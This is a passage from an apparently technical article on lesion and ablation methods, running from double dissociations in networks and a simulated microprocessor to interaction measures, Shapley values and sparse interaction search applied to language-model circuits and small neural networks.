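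*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent double dissociations in a network that has only one route and one mechanism. They are the tails of a bell curve that describes the network's performance. For example, suppose a network knows 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, and each word independently has a 50% chance of surviving a random lesion. In about 0.8% of damaged networks, at least eight more concrete than abstract words survive, a gap of 40 percentage points or more. In another 0.8%, the gap is at least as large in the other direction. Among 1,000 damaged networks, about eight would show each pattern, and a researcher could publish one of each as a double dissociation. Repeating the same type of lesion in many networks would expose the mistake, but retesting those two on the same words wouldn't, because the lesions are permanent.

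Double dissociations are still informative about Plaut's network, because the letter pathway and the clean-up loop do differ and the average effects of damaging them reflect the difference. But it would be wrong to describe this as a difference between a module for abstract words and a module for concrete words. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) defend the use of damage data on similar lines. They expected such data to keep constraining theories even when the components are less rigidly separate, and gave as examples two connectionist models of parts of the spelling process that blur the boundaries between modules. On this view, researchers should build a candidate network, damage it and compare its errors with the patients' errors, which is much more demanding than listing a theory's modules.

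*Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes systematic damage to a simple electrical system and argues that even when a system has modules, double dissociations typically won't reveal what they are.

### Breaking a microprocessor one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the lesion method on a much larger system that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The chip has 3,510 transistors, and the simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the chip could still start each game.

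Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any of the three games, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three. The remaining 385 each mattered for only one or two games. In some cases, removing the transistor stopped only one game, so the chip appeared to have some transistors specific to Donkey Kong and others specific to Space Invaders. By the usual logic, a transistor of the first kind and one of the second together form a double dissociation.

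But the chip's transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, so none is specialised for a game. A transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong presumably belonged to a circuit that Donkey Kong needed at start-up and the other two games did not. Jonas and Kording warn that the finding is unlikely to carry over to other games.

Many of the usual problems with lesion studies don't apply here, because each lesion removed exactly one transistor, and the chip behaves the same way every time and can't relearn after damage. The main problem was that each game mixes many operations, and the difference between two games doesn't correspond to any one function of the chip. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. The test also measured only whether each game started. A transistor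 with no effect on start-up might be essential a minute into play, or it might contribute to start-up without being necessary for it.

### Ablating language, maths and social reasoning in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues recently applied the same logic to language models. They started with a *localiser*, a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, each 12 items long, and recorded the activations at the output of every layer. The units whose activations differed most between sentences and non-words were labelled the model's "language units". In an 8-billion-parameter model with 131,072 layer-output units, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

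They then ablated these units in ten models and, as a control, equal numbers of randomly chosen units. Ablating the top 0.125% of language units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, with a standardised effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Ablating the top 1% made models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produce gibberish. Ablating random units did not have this effect.

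The control shows that losing just any 1% of units would not do the same damage. But units picked for responding strongly to sentences may have larger activations than random ones, so removing them may disturb the model more, and the control doesn't correct for this. The experiment also doesn't establish that the units serve only language. AlKhamissi and colleagues say that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task given in words. In terms of the toy circuits, language is an early link in a chain. These models receive only text, whereas a brain can receive an arithmetic problem by other routes.

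The researchers also tried localisers for two other kinds of thinking. One compared hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The other was meant to find units for *theory of mind*, the ability to reason about what others think, and compared stories about people with false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models showed the expected specialisation for arithmetic, and four for theory of mind.

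Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on 11 language models and five models that also take images. They added a crucial comparison, which was to ablate the maths units and test theory of mind. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, this lowered accuracy more than ablating the theory-of-mind units did. That is the opposite of a dissociation. In addition, ablating the units that were least active during the maths localiser did more damage to maths scores than ablating the most active ones. A localiser of this kind finds units that respond to a difference between stimuli, and the model's answer need not depend on them. (Setting a strongly negative activation to zero is also a large change, which might account for some of the damage.)

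The largest study so far chose its units differently and got much cleaner results. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains. They paired each problem with a close variant that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron in the MLP layers, they multiplied the difference in its activation between the two variants by the sensitivity of the answer to that neuron. The product estimates how much the neuron contributes to getting the right answer. They defined a task's critical neurons as the 0.1% with the highest products.

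They ablated one task's critical neurons while the model did a different task, replacing each activation with its value on the other variant of the problem. Across all pairs, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they did not. By domain, the losses were:

| Domain | Loss on its other tasks when its neurons are ablated | Loss on other domains' tasks when its neurons are ablated | Loss on its tasks when other domains' neurons are ablated |
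|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning doubly dissociate. Because this effect is an average over many pairs of tasks, it is much harder to attribute to a few extreme results. The evidence for social reasoning is weaker because its differences were not statistically significant in either direction.

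Damaging language neurons had very little effect on other domains, which seems to contradict AlKhamissi and colleagues, but the experiment's design partly explains the result. The prompts 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 need the same language processing, so swapping a language neuron's activation between them may change almost nothing. Han and colleagues partly addressed this concern with checks on one model, Qwen2.5-32B. When they used mean ablation instead of swapping, damaging language neurons still lowered scores in other domains by only 0.6 points. But the loss on other language tasks fell from 19.6 points to 6.2, so much of the original damage came from giving the model evidence for the wrong answer.

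Another control used GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. Its critical neurons separated language from the rest, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. Similar vocabulary within each domain is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern in the larger models. Four measures of prompt similarity also recovered the domains less well than neuron overlap did.

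"Modular" may overstate these results, because even tasks in the same domain have mostly different critical neurons. Two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of the neurons that were critical for either, against 3.0% for tasks in different domains. For two sets of 1,500 neurons, that is about 340 in common instead of 90. The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons the experimenter removes. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% reduced performance by 18.3 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, a ratio of about nine to one. Ablating the top 5% reduced it by 43.0 and 16.6 points, a ratio of less than three to one.

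All these experiments compare the effects of removing one set of units with the effects of removing another. None of the three studies reports ablating two domains' units together, so they would not have detected whether, for example, the units for physical and social reasoning can partly compensate for each other's loss.

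## Removing two units together

An experimenter can detect such compensation by removing two units both separately and together. For each input, four runs of the network give one value of I(A,B), and the estimate is the average of these values over many inputs.

The uncertainty of the estimate should come from the spread of I across inputs, and not from the spread of the four scores. Some inputs are easier than others, which raises or lowers all four scores together. This shared variation drops out of I, because the formula adds two of the scores and subtracts the other two. With n inputs, a 95% confidence interval is

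average I ± 1.96 × (standard deviation of I) / √n

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use this formula, which describes only the average, with 1,000 prompts. For two layers of GPT-2 small, they report an I of 0.216 ± 0.013, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.21 across prompts. If the values follow a bell curve, I is negative on about 15% of the prompts, even though the average is clearly positive.

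A search over many pairs needs a stricter threshold. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and even if none of them interacted, about 515 of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance.

Resample ablation also requires choosing whether the two replacement values in the joint run come from the same input. Suppose A and B both equal x, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Y = AB, which is 1 whenever the units are equal. Resampling either unit alone lowers the average Y to 0, a loss of 1. If the joint run takes both values from one other input, they are still equal, so the joint loss is 0 and I is −2. If it takes them from two different inputs, they are equal only half the time, so the joint loss is 1 and I is −1. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take both values from the same input.

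### Reading the sign

As in the toy circuits, a positive I fits redundancy, a backup or suppression, and a negative I fits an AND gate or serial dependence. Some researchers read the sign the other way round. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two learned features from the same biological pathway typically had only 0.74 times the summed effect on later features of removing each one alone. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy. Because joint effects almost never exceeded the sum, Kendiukhov also infers that the model has no gates that need several of a pathway's features at once.

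But an AND gate produces this pattern too, because removing one of its inputs already does all the damage, so removing the second adds none even though the gate needs both. The result doesn't establish that Geneformer contains AND gates either, since a measure of damage that has a maximum would give the same pattern. *Accordion* (2026) is more cautious about a similar result in a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Removing the second pass of each of three layers separately raised the model's prediction error by amounts totaling 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, while removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. The paper concludes that the layers' contributions aren't independent and leaves the mechanism open.

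Researchers often call two units redundant when removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) calls this "the signature of redundancy". Redundancy does produce this result, but suppression does too.

The usual reading also assumes that the units improve accuracy. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed units singly and in pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has hidden layers of 20 and 10 units and classified 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. They removed a unit from the first hidden layer by setting all its incoming weights to zero, which fixes its output at 0. Removing unit 5 raised accuracy on one class of digits by 3.14 percentage points, removing unit 10 raised it by 0.45, and removing both raised it by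 5.16.

Meyes and colleagues describe this as a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, which was their test for redundancy. Written as losses, however, the three changes are −3.14, −0.45 and −5.16, so I is −1.57. Two units can be redundant in doing harm if either alone is enough to keep the network from the right answer. The full benefit then comes only from removing both, so I is negative.

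They also found a pair of units whose joint removal made the network misclassify more than half of the images in one class that it still classified correctly when either unit was removed alone. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, I is +1 for each of these misclassified images. But I is −1 for an image that the intact network classifies correctly and gets wrong in all three ablated runs. The average I can therefore be small even when the network misclassifies a large proportion of images only under joint removal.

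### Overlapping layers in the Greater-Than circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the test to MLPs in GPT-2 small, using prompts such as

> The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17

Any number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The output score is the average logit of the endings above 32 minus the average logit of the endings up to 32. The first four MLPs, numbered 0 to 3, were removed by replacing each one's output with its mean over prompts whose starting year ends in 01.

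Hanna, Liu and Variengien described this *Greater-Than* circuit in 2023. They presented the early MLPs as a chain in which each MLP relies on the ones before it, except that MLP2 does not rely on MLP1. They did not remove MLPs in combination. In a pure chain, removing an earlier MLP takes away part of a later one's input, so *I* should be negative.

| Pair | I, mean ablation | I, resample ablation |
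|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 ± 0.018 | −0.282 ± 0.014 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 ± 0.021 | −0.429 ± 0.017 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 ± 0.015 | −0.394 ± 0.011 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 ± 0.013 | +0.194 ± 0.011 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 ± 0.011 | −0.057 ± 0.008 |
| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 ± 0.013 | +0.087 ± 0.010 |

Four of the six pairs fit the chain, but MLP1 and MLP2 do not. Removing MLP1 increases the loss by 0.374 and removing MLP2 increases it by 0.517, but removing both increases it by 1.107, so I is 1.107 − 0.374 − 0.517 = 0.216. Once MLP1 is gone, the increase from removing MLP2 rises from 0.517 to 0.733. Adding the two individual increases would underestimate the pair's joint importance by about a fifth.

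Both MLPs help in the intact network, so neither is a purely dormant backup. The pattern also differs from the toy suppression circuit, where one of the single losses is negative. Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that MLP2's function overlaps with MLP1's and MLP3's, and that MLP2 partly compensates when either is removed. The overlap may be larger than these values of I suggest, because any serial dependence between the same MLPs would lower I. The small value for MLP1 and MLP3 could also be the net result of two larger, opposing effects.

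Mean and resample ablation give I the same sign for every pair, but not always the same size. For MLP2 and MLP3, I is about 50% larger under mean ablation, and the two confidence intervals don't overlap. Comparing the two methods is a fairly mild test of robustness, since both take their replacement values from year-01 prompts.

### Serial dependence and conditional harm in the IOI circuit

In the IOI circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured I between each of the four S-inhibition heads and each of the nine heads that detect the repeated name (the duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads). To remove a head, they replaced its activations with those from a prompt that has the same template but no repeated name. All 36 values of I were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, and every 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

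The sign alone would also fit an AND gate. Serial dependence is the better explanation because Wang and colleagues had already traced the signal from the nine upstream heads to the S-inhibition heads. But no single pair forms a complete chain. The strongest interaction is between S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5. Removing 5.5 causes a loss of 1.08 when 8.6 is intact and 0.58 when 8.6 has been removed. In a complete chain, the second figure would be zero. The other S-inhibition heads probably carry much of the rest. Head 5.5's interactions with the four S-inhibition heads add up to −1.01, nearly the size of the loss from removing 5.5 alone, although this sum may differ from the effect of removing all four heads together.

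The S-inhibition heads have the opposite relationship with the two negative name-movers, which lower the score in the intact network. All eight of these pairs have a positive I, from 0.112 to 0.630. The table compares the strongest pair of this kind with the two pairs already described. (For the two IOI pairs, the joint loss follows from the published single losses and I.)

| First unit | Second unit | Loss without first | Loss without second | Loss without both | I | Second unit's loss once the first is gone |
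|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP1 | MLP2 | 0.374 | 0.517 | 1.107 | +0.216 | 0.733 |
| Head 8.6 | Head 5.5 | 1.214 | 1.082 | 1.793 | −0.503 | 0.579 |
| Head 8.6 | Head 10.7 | 1.214 | −1.249 | 0.595 | +0.630 | −0.619 |

Heads 8.6 and 10.7 aren't redundant, since 8.6 helps with the task and 10.7 hurts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call their relationship *conditional harm*, because 10.7 does about half as much harm when 8.6 is missing. The harm done by the other negative name-mover, 11.10, also falls, from 0.83 to 0.41. This is probably because the negative name-movers, like the name-movers, rely on the S-inhibition heads to direct their attention to "Mary", and otherwise lower that name's logit less. The same reasoning applies to the toy suppression circuit.

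Whether head 10.7 raises or lowers the score also depends on the name-movers. Removing it from the intact network raises the score by 1.25, but removing it when all three name-movers are missing lowers the score by 0.27.

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tested the IOI task on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a newer and larger model. Khemais searched for a small circuit for each of five sentence pairs, then set one head and one MLP from the circuit to zero, separately and together. Two of the five circuits contained no MLP, so the test covers only three instances. The absolute value of I was 0.124, 0.327 and 0.066 as a share of the combined size of the two single losses. These results show that such interactions occur in this model, but not how common they are.

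Khemais also derives a formula that helps explain why the sign of I is hard to predict. Imagine removing both units gradually, and let Y(s, t) be the score after removing a fraction s of A's output and a fraction t of B's. If the network is smooth, then

I = −∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ (∂²Y / ∂s ∂t) ds dt

The mixed derivative measures how quickly removing A changes the effect of removing B. In the AND circuit, Y = (1 − s)(1 − t), so the derivative is 1 everywhere and I is −1. In a deep network, the derivative depends on how the change from removing the earlier unit spreads through the layers in between, and on how sensitive the later unit is to that change. Neither single loss contains this information. In one of the three instances, both single losses were positive and I was −0.117, so the sign of I can differ from theirs.

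### The choice of scale

Changing the scale of the output score can remove an interaction as well as create one. Suppose the probability of the right answer is 0.8 in the intact network, 0.4 after removing either of two units alone, and 0.2 after removing both. The units interact on the probability scale, because removing both lowers the probability by 0.6, while the two separate drops add up to 0.8. They don't interact on the log-probability scale, because each removal halves the probability whether or not the other unit is present.

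| Score | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Logarithm of the probability | −0.22 | −0.92 | −0.92 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Log odds | 1.39 | −0.41 | −0.41 | −1.39 | −0.81 |

On the probability scale, the joint loss is 0.6 and the single losses add up to 0.8, which looks like serial dependence or an AND gate. But each removal halves the probability whether or not the other unit is present, so the units don't interact on the logarithmic scale. They do interact on the log-odds scale, which equals the logit difference when there are only two possible answers.

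None of these scales is correct for every purpose. The logarithm suits the hypothesis that each unit multiplies the probability by a fixed factor. The logit difference is better suited to the hypothesis that units add evidence for one answer over another, as attention heads roughly do when they write to the residual stream. An experimenter should choose the scale before looking at the results, because afterwards it's easy to find one that makes an unwanted interaction disappear.

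Some interactions keep their sign under any change of scale that preserves the order of the scores. If, on a given input, removing B raises the score when A is present and lowers it when A is absent, it does so on the new scale too, so I stays positive. The same holds for the toy OR circuit, where removing one unit changes nothing and removing both lowers the score. The positive I for MLP1 and MLP2 may depend on the scale. Removing MLP2 lowers the average score whether or not MLP1 is present, and only the amount differs, so stretching part of the scale could make the two amounts equal.

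### The choice of input

Two units can also interact on one input and not on another. The standard example is XOR, a function whose output is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. MacLeod and colleagues point out that changing the second input from 0 to 1 lowers the output if the first input is 1 and raises it if the first input is 0. Let A and B be the two inputs, and let ablation set them to 0:

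| A, B | Y intact | Y without A | Y without B | Y without both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (1, 1), removing either unit turns a wrong pairing into a right one and raises the output by 1, but removing both leaves it at 0. At (1, 0), B is already 0, so removing it does nothing and the units don't interact. If the four inputs are equally common, I averages +0.5, which is not its value on any of them.

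If the experimenter instead resamples, replacing each removed unit with an independent coin flip, every ablated run averages 0.5. I is then +0.5 at (1, 1) and (0, 0), where the intact output is 0, and −0.5 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), where it is 1. These values average to zero, although the units interact on every input. Averaging the absolute value of I would reveal the interaction.

### Averaging the interaction over inputs

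MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris (2023), in *Generalized Wick Decompositions*, give a framework that explains this cancellation. For a function f of two variables, they define the average interaction as

K(X,Y) = (average of f with x and y from the same input) − (average of f with x and y drawn separately)

If f is the product xy, K equals E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the ordinary covariance, so they call K the *generalized covariance*. For example, suppose (x, y) is equally likely to be (1, 1), (2, 2) or (3, 3). The average product is (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.67. If x and y are drawn separately, the average product is 2 × 2 = 4. The generalized covariance is the difference, about 0.67, which is the part of the average that comes from large values of x occurring together with large values of y.

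The average of f equals the value predicted from the two variables' separate distributions plus what their joint distribution adds. With more variables, the sum has one term for each way of dividing them into groups. MacLeod and colleagues call this the *generalized cumulant decomposition*.

Their *generalized Wick decomposition* does the same job for a single input (x₀, y₀). It splits f(x₀, y₀) into the average of f, a contribution from x₀ alone, a contribution from y₀ alone, and an interaction. They calculate the contribution from x₀ by averaging over y, and the other way round. The interaction is whatever remains, and for the product it equals

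(x₀ − average x)(y₀ − average y) − covariance

This measures how far x₀ and y₀ depart together from their averages, compared with how far they usually do. In the example, the product at (3, 3) is 9, which splits into 4.67 + 2 + 2 + 0.33. At (2, 2), neither variable departs from its average, so the product splits into 4.67 + 0 + 0 − 0.67. The interaction terms average to zero over all inputs. If f is a sum instead of a product, there is no interaction on average or on any single input.

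The generalized covariance is closely related to the average I under resample ablation. Suppose A and B alone determine the output, neither influences the other, and the replacement values come from the same collection of inputs as the test. The values of A and B come from the same input in the intact run and from different inputs in each single-ablation run. The average I is then −K if the two replacement values in the joint run come from different inputs, and −2K if they come from the same one. K is 1 in the earlier example with Y = AB, which is why I was −1 and −2 in these two cases.

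The average I is therefore zero whenever A and B vary independently across the inputs, even if the output strongly combines them, as in the XOR example. An experimenter can avoid this forced cancellation by testing the network on one kind of input and taking the replacement values from another, as in the IOI experiment, where every test prompt repeats a name and no replacement prompt does.

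## Measuring interactions among many units

A network of n units has n(n − 1)/2 pairs but 2ⁿ subsets, and each subset is a separate ablation experiment. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs and about 67 million subsets. All 144 heads of GPT-2 small form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, too many to test. Testing only the pairs is feasible, but it can miss interactions that involve three or more units.

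### Interactions among three or more units

The pair formula takes the joint loss and subtracts what the single losses explain. For three units, the experimenter also subtracts what the pairs explain:

I(A,B,C) = L(ABC) − L(A) − L(B) − L(C) − I(A,B) − I(A,C) − I(B,C)

The same steps work for a set T of any size and lead to a general formula, the *Möbius transform* of the losses:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |R|) L(R), summed over every subset R of T

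Here |T| is the number of units in T. For a single unit, I(T) is its loss. Adding up I(T) over every non-empty subset T of a set S gives exactly L(S). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a version of this for language models, and it explains why a head's individual score may not predict the effect of removing it along with others.

Suppose three units, A, B and C, each equal 1 when active and 0 otherwise. Each active unit adds 1 to the output Y, and Y increases by 1 more if at least one of them is active, so Y = A + B + C + max(A, B, C).

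| Units removed | Y | Loss | Sum of the single losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The interaction is zero for every pair, so testing every pair would suggest that the three units are independent. But removing all three has a total effect of 4, while their individual effects sum to 3, so I(A,B,C) is +1. More generally, if any one of k units is enough to produce an output, removing fewer than k of them will not reveal the redundancy.

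The sign of a three-way interaction is even harder to interpret than the sign of a pair. If all three units are necessary for the output, removing one, two or three of them lowers it by 1. Each pair then has an I of −1, and the triple has an I of 1 + 3 − 3 = +1. If any one of the three suffices, the triple's I is also +1, so only the values for single units and pairs distinguish the two cases.

Noise is also a problem because it grows with the number of units. Calculating I takes four scores for a pair, eight for a triple and 1,024 for a set of ten units. If each score has an independent error of typical size σ, the typical error in I is 2σ for a pair, about 2.8σ for a triple and 32σ for ten units.

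### The Shapley value

Another approach is to calculate one number per unit that takes every subset into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced such a number to game theory in the 1950s, as a way to divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Keinan and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2004, in a method called *multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis*.

Let v(S) be the network's score when only the units in S are present. Starting with every unit removed, the experimenter puts them back one at a time in some order and records how much the score changes when unit i returns. The *Shapley value* of i is the average of that change over all n! orders:

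γᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(units before i, and i) − v(units before i)]

The values add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with everything removed. Interchangeable units get the same value, and a unit that never changes the score gets zero. A unit's value for the sum of two scores is the sum of its values for each score. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) notes that only the Shapley value satisfies all four conditions. The paper also applies the method to outputs that are more than a single number. For a network that generates pictures of faces, v(S) is a set of 32 images, so each unit's contribution is also a set of images.

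In the toy AND circuit, the first unit restored adds 0 and the second adds 1. In the OR circuit, the first adds 1 and the second adds 0. Each unit's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is 0.5 in both circuits, so Shapley values can't be used to distinguish them.

The pairwise *Shapley interaction* measures how two units interact in a network of many units. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) calculate it in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* by treating the two units as one and finding the Shapley value of the combined unit. They then subtract each unit's Shapley value in a network from which the other is missing. For AND this gives 1 − 0 − 0 = +1, and for OR it gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. With only two units, the result is always −I, because it measures what the units add when present, whereas I measures what the network loses when they are removed.

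| Circuit | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | I | Shapley interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| Chain | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | +1 |
| OR | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Dormant backup | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Suppression | 1.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |

The Shapley value can be computed from the Möbius transform by dividing each interaction equally among its members. It equals the unit's single loss, plus half of I for every pair that contains the unit, a third of I for every triple that contains it, and so on. This gives 0.5 for both AND (1 − ½) and OR (0 + ½). A unit can also have a large effect and a Shapley value of zero. In the XOR circuit with both inputs at 1, whichever unit is put back first raises the output by 1, and the other lowers it by 1. Each unit's average over the two orders is therefore zero, although either unit can flip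 the output.

With more than two units, the Shapley interaction averages the comparison of A and B over many states of the rest of the network, whereas I(A,B) compares them only with the rest intact. The two measures therefore no longer differ only in sign. In the three-unit circuit with the extra point, A and B don't interact while C is present (0), but they are redundant when C is missing (−1). Their Shapley interaction is the average, −0.5, so it detects a redundancy that the ordinary pair test misses.

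### Single and multiple lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared single removals with Shapley values in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders and, with 19 neurons and 51 connections, is small enough to study closely. Twelve input neurons receive a compressed description of two frames of the game, and each of the six output neurons represents an action. An evolutionary algorithm built the network by adding and removing neurons and connections. The network averages 337 points, compared with 148 for random actions and 1,652 for a typical human.

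The researchers first removed each neuron and each connection separately, measuring every lesioned network in 512 trials of 16 games. To estimate the Shapley values, they sampled 1,000 random orders of the neurons and of the connections, which required about 70,000 different combinations of lesions. (Input neurons have negative numbers. An arrow marks a connection, so 0 → 0 is a connection from neuron 0 to itself.)

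| | Single removals | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Most important neurons | −1 and −9 | 0 |
| Neurons that most reduce the score | 4 and −5 | −4 |
| Most important connection | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Connection −4 → 0 | Almost no effect | Large negative value |

Cutting the connection 0 → 0 did more damage than cutting any other single connection. However, removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections, including 0 → 0, did almost no damage.

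Fakhar and Hilgetag traced this to a conflict between two connections. Neuron 0 stands for "no action". Input from neuron −4 excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Removing only the self-connection makes neuron 0 overactive, and the player freezes. Removing the input as well leaves no excitation to inhibit, so the network plays normally. Neuroscientists, who first described this effect in cats, call it a *paradoxical lesion effect*, in which a second lesion repairs the damage done by the first.

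As a simplification, let the score be 1 if the network plays and 0 if it freezes. The score is 1 with both connections intact, 0 without only the self-connection, 1 without only the input, and 1 without both. The single losses are therefore 1 for the self-connection and 0 for the input, the joint loss is 0, and I is −1. The Shapley values are 0.5 for the self-connection and −0.5 for the input. The input's value is negative, even though removing it from the intact network changes nothing, because the input makes the network freeze when the self-connection is missing.

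The Shapley interaction here is +1, the same as for AND. Fakhar and Hilgetag call a positive value "net-synergy", but these connections don't cooperate as the inputs to an AND gate do, because one cancels the harm that the other would cause. Suppression can give I either sign. I is positive in the toy suppression circuit, where one unit suppresses something useful, and negative here, where a connection suppresses something harmful.

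Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave biased rankings and that the Shapley values were more accurate. But single lesions correctly measure the effect of one removal in an intact network, whereas Shapley values average that effect over networks with many other lesions.

When units are added in a random order, the number present before a given unit is added is equally likely to be anything from none to all but one. About half the measurements behind a Shapley value therefore come from networks missing at least half their units, and many of those networks probably can't play at all. The explanation also fits the connections better than it fits neuron 0, since removing that neuron removes both the self-connection and the harmful input.

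The pairwise results are less certain than the Shapley values. To save computation, Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 100 orders for each pair of connections instead of 1,000. They kept only interactions more than two standard deviations from the mean. They describe this threshold as arbitrary, and it affects how many paradoxical effects they found.

### Shapley values from stroke patients

Researchers can't choose which lesions to study in people. In *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke*, Toba, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) used brain scans and movement scores from 272 stroke patients. They divided the brain into 150 regions and nerve tracts, plus one region for everything else, which gives 2¹⁵¹ possible lesion patterns.

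They filled the gap with a *random forest*, a prediction method that combines many decision trees. It learned from the patients' data which lesions are associated with weakness on the left side of the body, then predicted the outcome for the lesion patterns needed to estimate the Shapley values. The largest contributions came from the internal capsule, the corticospinal tract and a pathway to the cerebellum, all in the right hemisphere. This result is plausible because the corticospinal tract is the main route for voluntary movement.

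The predictions were right for 95% of patients when the model was trained on all the other patients each time. Toba and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 80%, which they obtained by shuffling the scores. But only 30 of the 272 patients had left-sided weakness, so predicting "no weakness" for everyone would have been right 89% of the time. The test also covers only lesions that patients had, while many of the damage patterns used to calculate a Shapley value involve half the brain or more.

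### Finding a few interactions with random subsets

If only a few interactions matter, an experimenter can find them without testing every pair. Suppose exactly two of a network's 100 units are redundant with each other, so that the output fails only when both are missing. Testing every pair would take 4,950 joint removals. Instead, the experimenter can remove a random half of the units, check whether the output fails, and repeat with new random subsets.

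Each run tests every pair at once. If the output fails, the redundant pair must be among the missing units. If it doesn't fail, the run rules out every pair of missing units. A wrong pair that shares one unit with the right pair has a 75% chance of fitting the result of any one run, and one that shares neither has a 62.5% chance. After 40 runs, the chance that any wrong pair still fits all the results is about 0.2%.

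Measurements are noisy, and several interactions may contribute to each score. Researchers therefore treat each run as an equation in which the measured loss equals the sum of the unknown effects of the missing units and their combinations. There are far more unknowns than equations, so they look for a *sparse fit*, a solution in which nearly all the unknowns are zero.

SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to find interactions among hundreds of parts. It assumes that few interactions matter and that each involves only a few units. It chooses subsets that mix many candidate interactions in known ways, then separates them with techniques from coding theory. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions of up to five units among 100, a search over about 79 million possible sets.

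ProxySPEX reduces the number of runs by a factor of about ten with a further assumption, which is that interactions are *hierarchical*: if a set of units has an important interaction, so do its smaller subsets. The method has four steps:

1. Remove random subsets and record the model's output for each.
2. Train a series of small decision trees to predict the output from the list of what is present, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
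3. Extract the interactions from the trees and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tests.
4. If it improves the predictions, re-estimate the size of those interactions from the original measurements.

The trees stand in for the language model, and an experimenter can analyse them completely with little computation. Butler and colleagues checked the assumption on a film-review sentiment task and an image-caption task. When they dropped one member from each of the largest interactions, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest. These were interactions between parts of the input, such as words, so the check doesn't establish that attention heads behave the same way.

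Both methods measure an interaction with a *Fourier coefficient*:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| v(S), summed over every subset S of the n units

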